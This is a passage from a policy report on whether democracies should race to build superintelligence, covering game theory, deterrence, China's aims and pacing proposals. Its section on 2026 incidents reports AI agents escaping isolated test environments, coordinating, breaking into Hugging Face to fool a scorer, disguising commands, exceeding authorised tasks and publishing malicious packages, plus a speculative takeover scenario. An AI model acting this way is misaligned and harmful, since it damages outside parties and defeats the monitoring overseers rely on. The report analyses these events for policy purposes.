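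| | Safe win | Rival's safe win | Disaster | Expected value | Value if e = 0.5 | Value if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full care | 40% | 60% | 0% | 1 − 0.6e | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Cut corners | 49% | 30% | 21% | 0.79 − 0.3e | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Cutting corners halves the chance that the rival wins but brings a 21 per cent chance of disaster. It has the higher expected value only if e is more than 0.7, meaning that a rival's win would be more than 0.7 times as bad as a disaster. Treating a rival's victory as the worst possible outcome therefore makes the reckless choice look reasonable. A government that thinks a rival's win would be as bad as a disaster should accept the 21 per cent risk, while one that thinks it would be half as bad should take full care.

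Advocates can object that the example is unfair because a rival might be careless too. If a rival's win also had a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, cutting corners would be worthwhile once e passed about 0.57. A reckless rival therefore strengthens the case for taking risks to beat it. But the total chance of disaster would then be 18 per cent if the democracy took full care and 30 per cent if it didn't, so by cutting corners it would still be accepting more danger to improve its chance of winning.

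In Katzke and Futerman's example, which also depends on enmity, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds it, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that thinks both results equally bad will build. But if China would certainly keep control of its system, and the government thought Chinese dominance half as bad as losing control, it would see building and holding back as equally bad. This report considers whether rival lock-in is as bad as losing control where it compares all the disasters together.

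Enmity can also change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Politicians who describe a rival's victory as the end of freedom increase enmity. They may be right about the rival, but their warning can also lead to less safety testing if it reaches the people who decide how much to do.

### The incidents of 2026

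Three episodes in 2026 provide some evidence about how well leading companies control the systems they already have.

In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, on isolated computers without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

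The agents communicated through a service OpenAI had provided for installing software packages and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

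The agents' attack on Hugging Face seems to have started with impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to generate correct flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they tried to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check where flags came from.

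Passing a test is a narrow aim, and in a summary of the investigation under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Some refused to join in, but others were easy to persuade. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task, but when another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. These were small, obvious tests aimed at the scorer, but the same trick could mislead a person reading the logs.

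The attack gives some support to the theory that power is useful for almost any aim. Agents that only needed to pass a test collected passwords, administrator rights and computing power, and some stopped working on their own tasks to gather resources for the group. But OpenAI had asked them to break into software, so their break-ins are less surprising than they would be from a system with a peaceful job.

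People had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were misusing the package service, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring triggered an alert.

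OpenAI says it left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It estimates that the setup it uses for ChatGPT can make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer, and that its monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. METR's investigation did not independently check these claims, because its agreement with the company did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. If the claims are correct, the attack had more to do with carelessness than with an unsolved scientific problem. That is only partly reassuring, because a sprint means accepting less care.

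None of the published accounts attributes the lapse to competition. However, OpenAI paused some training while it made repairs, and it says the work took substantial engineering effort and delayed its most advanced research. This supports the assumption the model depends on, that safety slows developers down.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the connection open. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

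The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its targets were real and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run it had reasoned that doing this was "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

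Anthropic calls this mostly an operational failure and found no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal. It acknowledges that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison, but suggests that more advanced models may behave better. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and OpenAI's next model is evidence against it.

On 28 September OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at complex tasks and at persisting until they were finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety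 systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. So a more capable model is not automatically easier to control. Commercial pressure does not always force a release either, since OpenAI found the fault beforehand and gave up the planned launch.

Its monitoring also seems to have improved. On 20 September a different research model bypassed a network restriction during training and reached an outside chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an alert went out after 15 minutes, compared with more than a week in July. But staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, which is a long time when the model works much faster than people.

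It is harder to say what this means for much more powerful systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, expects that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. It could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring, until governments depended on systems that it controlled. She warns that future agents may hide their tracks better, so there may never be another warning as clear. A reader of her article suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. Both may be right about July, because a system can do great damage while pursuing a test score. But Cotra's timetable is a personal judgement, and each stage of her account needs abilities that the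 July agents did not show.

The most useful evidence for the argument about racing may be how long people took to understand what was happening. About eight weeks passed between the first warning signs in late May and OpenAI's discovery of the attack on 19 July. In the earlier hypothetical example of self-improving AI, capability took eight months to double at first and only one month by the fourth doubling. After an eight-week delay at the slow pace, engineers would face a system about a fifth more capable than the one that gave the first warning. At the fast pace, it would be about four times as capable. Developers often make technology safe by learning from small failures, and they would have fewer chances to do so if AI improved as quickly as the argument for racing assumes.

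### Would a large lead buy enough time?

Advocates can reply that this is why a democracy needs to be well ahead. A company with a rival close behind may feel unable to stop after a warning like the one in July, while a country with Aschenbrenner's two-year lead could spend six months fixing the problem. A careful country in front might also prevent a careless rival from building an uncontrollable system first.

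Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this reply. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 0.2 chance of a safe win, worth 1 to it. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.4 chance of an outcome worth 0.5 to it, an expected value of 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking the leader. If the leader doubled its lead to 0.4, it could raise its safety level to 0.8 without being overtaken.

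In this formula, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 doubles the lead that the leader needs for the same level of safety, because the second team becomes more willing to take risks. A country that convinces its rival that losing would mean permanent subjection therefore makes its own lead less useful.

The lead over the next team matters too, whichever country that team is in. If two American companies are a month apart, a two-year lead over China does not by itself give the first company time to be careful. The companies may mind each other's success much less than they would mind China's, which helps, but they still compete for customers and investors. The government could merge them, at the risk of putting too much power in few hands, or require them all to take the same precautions.

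A lead gives a country time to solve the control problem, but that time may not be enough. If it took five years to learn how to control a superintelligence, a country two years ahead would eventually have to choose between building a system it did not understand and letting its rival catch up. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might attack if it thought it could no longer win, and that if the race were close enough to prevent this, the leader would have no margin left for safety. A government might also choose not to use its lead for safety at all.

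How a team gets its lead also matters. In the model, a team can get ahead through greater capability or weaker precautions, but only greater capability allows it to take more care over safety. Export controls and better protection against theft could widen the capability gap without any cuts to safety testing. A sprint gains at least part of its lead by cutting the safety work that the lead was meant to allow.

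## Is the rival racing, and how would it answer a sprint?

How much of a lead a sprint gains also depends on how the rival responds. The earlier comparison of racing and holding back treated the rival's effort as fixed, but the Chinese government can watch American companies and change its plans. Suppose the chance that the rival reaches powerful AI first depends on what both sides do, as in this table of invented numbers.

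| | Rival keeps its ordinary pace | Rival sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies keep their ordinary pace | 20% | 45% |
| Democracies sprint | 10% | 20% |

Sprinting lowers the danger for the democracies in either column, but comparing the cells within a column assumes that the rival will do the same thing whatever the democracies do. If it would sprint only because they did, they are choosing between the top-left cell and the bottom-right one. The danger is 20 per cent in both, so they would gain nothing by sprinting, and both sides would be taking less care. If the rival is sprinting already, a sprint by the democracies lowers the danger from 45 to 20 per cent, and the case for it is much stronger.

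### Two games

Two models from game theory fit this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side would most like neither to race, and it races only if it expects the other to.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, describes a race that can be either game. Exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses an ordinary pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into safety. The country that develops AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control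 and war.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) on average and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and a trust dilemma when c is 3.

| | c = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | c = 3 (trust dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
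| Both keep their ordinary pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for the faster, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When c is 1, a country always accelerates, because it gets 7 rather than 6 if the other holds back and 5 rather than 3 if the other accelerates. When c is 3, it gets 5 rather than 6 by accelerating alone, so it has no reason to break an agreement. But if it expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it then gets 3 rather than 1.

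Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because it could lead to war, an uncontrollable AI or the end of democracy at home. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. They conclude that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

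That conclusion depends heavily on valuing the outcome of holding back alone at 0. An advocate of racing would value it at −100, because a country that held back alone might be subjugated forever. The country would then need to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If a mutual race were nearly as bad, at −90, the figure would fall to 56 per cent. Fear of a rival's victory therefore makes restraint harder to agree on, unless both sides fear the race itself almost as much.

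Root (2026), also writing for RAND, reaches a grimmer result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his simplest model, a one-round game between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but each country does better by undermining the other, so they sabotage each other. The incentives to compete grew stronger when he added "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear when he included dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse and AI systems with the wrong aims.

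Root disagrees with Katzke and Futerman, the two critics of racing, more about what to put into the model than about logic. They start with the shared dangers, while Root adds them at the end. All three think cooperation becomes possible when those dangers are large enough. But none of them measures how large the dangers are, so we cannot tell from their models which game the two countries are playing.

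An agreement is easier to keep while powerful AI seems far away, so people who expect it within a year or two have the least reason to hope for one. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version of the game in which the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI, and get the ordinary benefits of AI along the way. In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, where c is 1, suppose AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving in any round. Restraint can then last if the country that holds back gets about 0.11 more per round than it would by accelerating. If the chance is one in two, it has to get 1 more.

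### Whose preferences count?

These models give each country a single set of preferences, but the decision belongs to rulers, who may not want what their citizens want. One of the three dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, the concentration of power, is terrible for citizens but may be what a ruler wants. A ruler also gets most of the glory from a victory, while most of the people who die in a war are others. A regime may therefore prefer winning even if most of its people would prefer restraint.

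Suppose the rival's rulers count the shared harm as only 1, while the democracy's voters count it as 3. The rulers accelerate whatever the democracy does. The democracy would have preferred restraint, but it expects the rival to accelerate, so it does better to accelerate too. A race therefore starts even though only one government has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma.

This is a serious objection to the trust dilemma, though it doesn't prove that autocracies will race. An AI that nobody can control would threaten a dictator as much as an elected president, and a leader who already rules unopposed has less to gain from a gamble. The objection also applies to democracies. A president who wanted to escape elections might value victory more than the voters did, and so might a company's owners, who would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership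 knows how Xi Jinping weighs the gains from winning against the danger.

### Would the loser wait to lose?

A country that expected to lose might attack before the race was over. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would do little to reassure them, since the Soviet Union collapsed that year. A nuclear attack on the United States would risk their own destruction, but they might judge that cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres would lead only to a limited war. In one war game about a race to advanced AI, players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

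Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think this danger could become a safeguard. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

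A rival could start by spying on AI companies, then covertly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power plants, first by hacking and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could widen the conflict to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a project could not easily protect itself, since a data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. They want the powers to agree on this ladder of responses in advance, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a harmless facility by mistake.

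They therefore reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites would easily spot it and China would try to stop it. As evidence that governments consider preventive attacks, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the case also shows that leaders may decide against such an attack.

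Critics doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on threats of sabotage, would keep the peace. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the doctrine for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory. In the Cold War, each side could strike back after an attack, so neither gained by striking first, but MAIM depends on a readiness to strike first. They also argue that neither country could be sure when the other's project had become dangerous, so each would watch for signs with a suspicion close to paranoia. Wildeford makes a related point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a nuclear attack, by contrast, is a clear line to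 respond to.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these complaints are about the race itself, since states would fear and misread each other's projects with or without a deterrence doctrine. They do propose a red line, which a country would cross by letting a huge number of AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They also think a vague threat can work, because American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on the power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested them.

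The argument about racing depends more on whether a sprint would provoke sabotage than on whether sabotage would keep the peace. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. He multiplies these to get about a 25 per cent chance that this sequence slows AI down.

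The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and the action might be no worse than hacking. Still, any assessment of a sprint's downsides should include a numerical estimate of this risk, and the leading arguments for racing do not include one.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and spread out and protect its own data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting data centres would alarm a rival. Mazarr is less worried because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one country could take over. Frelinger and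 Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to prepare for the dangers of the transition instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, a rival has little reason to attack, but a country also has little chance of winning a decisive advantage, which is the main reason to sprint. If he is wrong, a country could win that advantage, and its rival would have a motive to stop it. Advocates of a sprint can hope for something in between, an advance fast enough to win but quiet enough that China notices too late. Delaney thinks such a surprise is possible but unlikely, given how steadily AI has improved. Political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees that speed must be dangerous, arguing in her contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race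 and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

### What is China trying to do?

China is competing in AI, but it is harder to say whether its government is racing to build superintelligence first. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set targets for the size of the industry and dealt at length with using AI throughout the economy. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's leadership body, called for attention to a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. These documents describe a government that wants AI used widely, and it may also want to build superintelligence first, but that is a separate aim.

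Mazarr reports that most accounts of official thinking agree with this reading. They say Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI and giving away open models count as much as having the best system, and do not think a decisive defeat is near. Delaney adds that more of the influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models can grow into superintelligence. An American sprint, among other things, might suddenly change their minds and push China from a measured pace into a panic.

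Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI and was short of advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Such statements help companies recruit engineers and attract investors, so they deserve the same caution as Altman's. But they do show that leading Chinese companies want to build these systems, and the government could take over the effort.

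Announced spending suggests that China's AI effort is smaller than America's. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, in computing and AI over three years. A month earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to spend up to 500 billion dollars on American data centres over four years, about seven times as much per year. But companies may not spend what they announce, and a company that cannot buy the chips it wants may spend less than it would like. Low spending is therefore better evidence of China's capacity than of its intentions.

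A secret state programme remains possible, but Katzke and Futerman think one would be very hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. The lack of public evidence is therefore some evidence that no such programme exists, though it is weaker evidence if China can train models on rented computers abroad. The difficulty of hiding large data centres is also the best argument for inspections, which would work better against a few giant projects than against AI in general.

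American companies did much to popularise the race story, and Altman and Zuckerberg both invoked China when they wanted something from Washington. This gives us reason to expect the companies to publicise alarming evidence about China and keep quiet about reassuring evidence. But the story could still be true. Even if Altman was wrong in 2017 about a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project, Chinese companies may have started racing since then.

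The belief that China is racing may also have helped to make it true. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, partly out of fear of what China would do with them, and Chinese leaders have since pushed harder to make their own. The evidence that America is racing must look quite strong from Beijing. A congressional commission has asked for a crash programme, and Abraham and colleagues note that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. A cautious Chinese official could make the same worst-case argument about America that Americans make about China.

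The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its subject is the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China also welcomed the dialogue (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

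Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave more detail on 10 November, a week before the US and Chinese presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

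Agreeing to the warning line is weak evidence of what either side intends, because a government determined to win would lose almost nothing by doing so. Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. The warning line could still be useful, since it would give each government a way to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

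### Races that nobody else was running

A country may also discover, after spending the money and building the weapon, that the rival it feared was not racing. This could be called arms-race regret. It concerns what actually happened, whereas the minimax regret rule compares hypothetical shortfalls.

The best-known case is the Manhattan Project. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many of the physicists who joined the project feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But the German army had given up on a quick weapon by 1942. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team learned from papers found in Strasbourg that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

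Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project only because of the German threat, asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb effort. He returned to Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled why colleagues who shared his doubts had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. The project tested its first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

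The fear had been reasonable at the start, and the war with Japan gave the project a new purpose. But stopping would have required those in authority to see the end of the German threat as a reason to stop, and Rotblat was not one of them. The race also helped a different rival. Soviet spies took secrets from the project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The "missile gap" shows how a wrong estimate can drive a build-up even in peacetime. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile force, made some of the highest estimates. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories produced missiles like sausages. In September 1961, with the help of satellite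 photographs, the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union had about four, and the United States had several dozen missiles.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and he expanded the American force even after the photographs came in. It grew to 1,054 land-based missiles, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600. The gap that Americans had feared in 1960 appeared after they had raced to close it, though historians disagree about how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one.

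In 1944 nobody doubted Hitler's aims, but it was unclear what his scientists could do. Outsiders have a fair idea of what Chinese AI models can do, because Chinese companies publish many of them, but they cannot observe China's intentions directly. More intelligence would therefore settle less than it did in 1961. In one respect, though, the case for racing is stronger now, because a country that was a little behind in missiles could still retaliate, whereas a decisive advantage in AI might take that ability away.

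The opposite mistake is to hold back and find out later that the rival did not. Abraham and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of restraint between enemies. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge germ-weapons programme after signing it. An accident at one of its plants in 1979 killed more than 60 people. The United States had given up its own germ weapons but was not conquered, because the Soviet weapons gave no decisive advantage. If powerful AI does give one, a country that trusted a cheating rival might not get the chance to recover.

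## Can democracies slow down and still stay ahead?

A country that is far enough ahead can slow down without trusting its rival to do the same. The usual argument omits this option because it assumes that democracies must either sprint or surrender. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, alone or by agreement, while trying to keep a lead. How much the democracies can slow down depends on how far ahead they are and on how a slowdown by American companies would affect China's progress.

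### Amodei's change of position

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because others would go ahead regardless. He saw one way for democracies to gain some time, which was to deny China advanced chips and use the delay to build powerful AI more carefully. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as a commitment to racing. By June, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic was suggesting that the world might benefit from a slowdown if global peers agreed to it and somebody could enforce it.

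In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei no longer made a slowdown conditional on a global agreement. He gave two reasons, the acceleration he had seen since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so using them to study the dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models go wrong in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two spent learning from them could greatly reduce the risk.

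His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR's, the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Banks already have regulators working among their staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law. Third, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify it. Anthropic committed to the first step at once and had begun working with evaluators by November. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems building their own successors. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible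 and undesirable".

The change is smaller than it sounds. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the September essay's condition that the democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. To protect that lead, Amodei wants better defences against model theft and the kind of controls on chips and distillation that Anthropic recommended in May, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. In both essays, the democracies gain time by holding China back and use it to be more careful. By September, he wanted them to use more of that time for care and to bind themselves to doing so.

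### How large is the lead?

In late 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones. It started from work by the research group Epoch AI, which compares when American and Chinese companies release similar models and finds an average gap of about seven months. Release dates probably understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's writer would add about two months to the gap for this.

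China would be further behind without American work to follow. ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the computers that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how AI ability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments to estimate that copying American models shortens that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind on its own, and suspects the true figure is higher. Labs that arrive later can also buy specialised training data for a fraction of the original price and adopt methods others have already proved.

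IFP has little direct evidence for its estimate that distillation is worth half a year, but new safeguards may test it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its latest safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. If IFP is right, the gap should widen as those safeguards take effect. A gap that stayed the same could mean that copying mattered less than IFP thinks, or that it had continued by other routes. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and ChinaTalk points out that hiding a model's reasoning does not hide the code it writes or the steps it takes on a customer's computer.

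Parrack (2026), in the Forethought article *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the American lead in computing power matters more than its lead in months. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China overall. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, because researchers gain less from each extra experiment they run at the same time. The American lab could therefore match its counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own computing power. With 57 per cent, it could stay about 1.4 times as fast and use the rest for safety and security.

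The spare computers would also run AI workers. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's half a unit. This weakens the fear that a slower United States would be defenceless, unless a small lead in quality matters more than having many more machines.

These estimates are less consistent than they seem. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, a doubling is worth a little over three months. A 3.5-fold advantage would then be worth about six months, nearly the whole gap Epoch observes. On Parrack's ratio, chips alone could explain why China is behind, and copying might hardly matter. The two ratios may measure different things, since IFP compares groups of labs and Parrack compares a single pair.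 But the claim that China relies heavily on American work depends on which ratio is the right one to use.

Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months is a target for 2028 that assumes governments adopt the controls it recommends. On IFP's figures, ending distillation would only just bring the lead to 12 months. A 24-month lead would take well over a hundred times China's computing power, unless self-improving AI compounded the advantage, as Anthropic expects.

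The newsletter ChinAI doubts that AGI will arrive soon, because its author has heard since 2017 that it is two years away. If AGI arrived later than predicted, any lead would have more time to disappear.

### Why slowing the leader can slow the follower

MTS Live's *America First* points out that people who argue against slowing down sometimes claim both that China would overtake a slower America and that China advances by copying American models. If copying drives China's progress, slowing American models should slow Chinese ones too. ChinaTalk compares this to cycling, where a rider just behind the leader faces less wind and can keep up with less effort.

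Suppose the United States has a lead equal to six months of its own work at full speed, and then slows to half speed.

| How China makes progress | American lead after a year | Time to catch up if America stopped completely |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely on its own, at full speed | None | 6 months |
| Half on its own, half by following | 3 months | 12 months |
| Entirely by following | 6 months | Never |

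In the middle row, American companies make six months' progress during the year. China makes six months' progress on its own and three more by following, so it closes half the gap. The United States loses half a month of lead for each month it delays powerful AI, so a six-month lead allows a delay of about a year. The two-year delay that Amodei would like requires a 12-month lead.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, comes close to the middle row. They put America's lead in raw ability at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, so they think the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone. To illustrate how that time might help, they imagine a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over if development runs at full speed, and about 40 per cent if the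 government limits the risk that companies may take while staying ahead of China. Even 40 per cent would be a terrible risk.

Advocates of pacing count the same advantage twice if they assume both that blocking copying would lengthen the American lead and that China would still slow down when American companies did. Without copying, China might fall 13 months behind, but its pace would no longer depend on American progress. A 13-month lead over an independent rival allows 13 months of delay, about as much as a lead of six and a half months over a rival that depends on the leader for half its progress. Measures against distillation would make the lead more secure but might not allow a longer delay.

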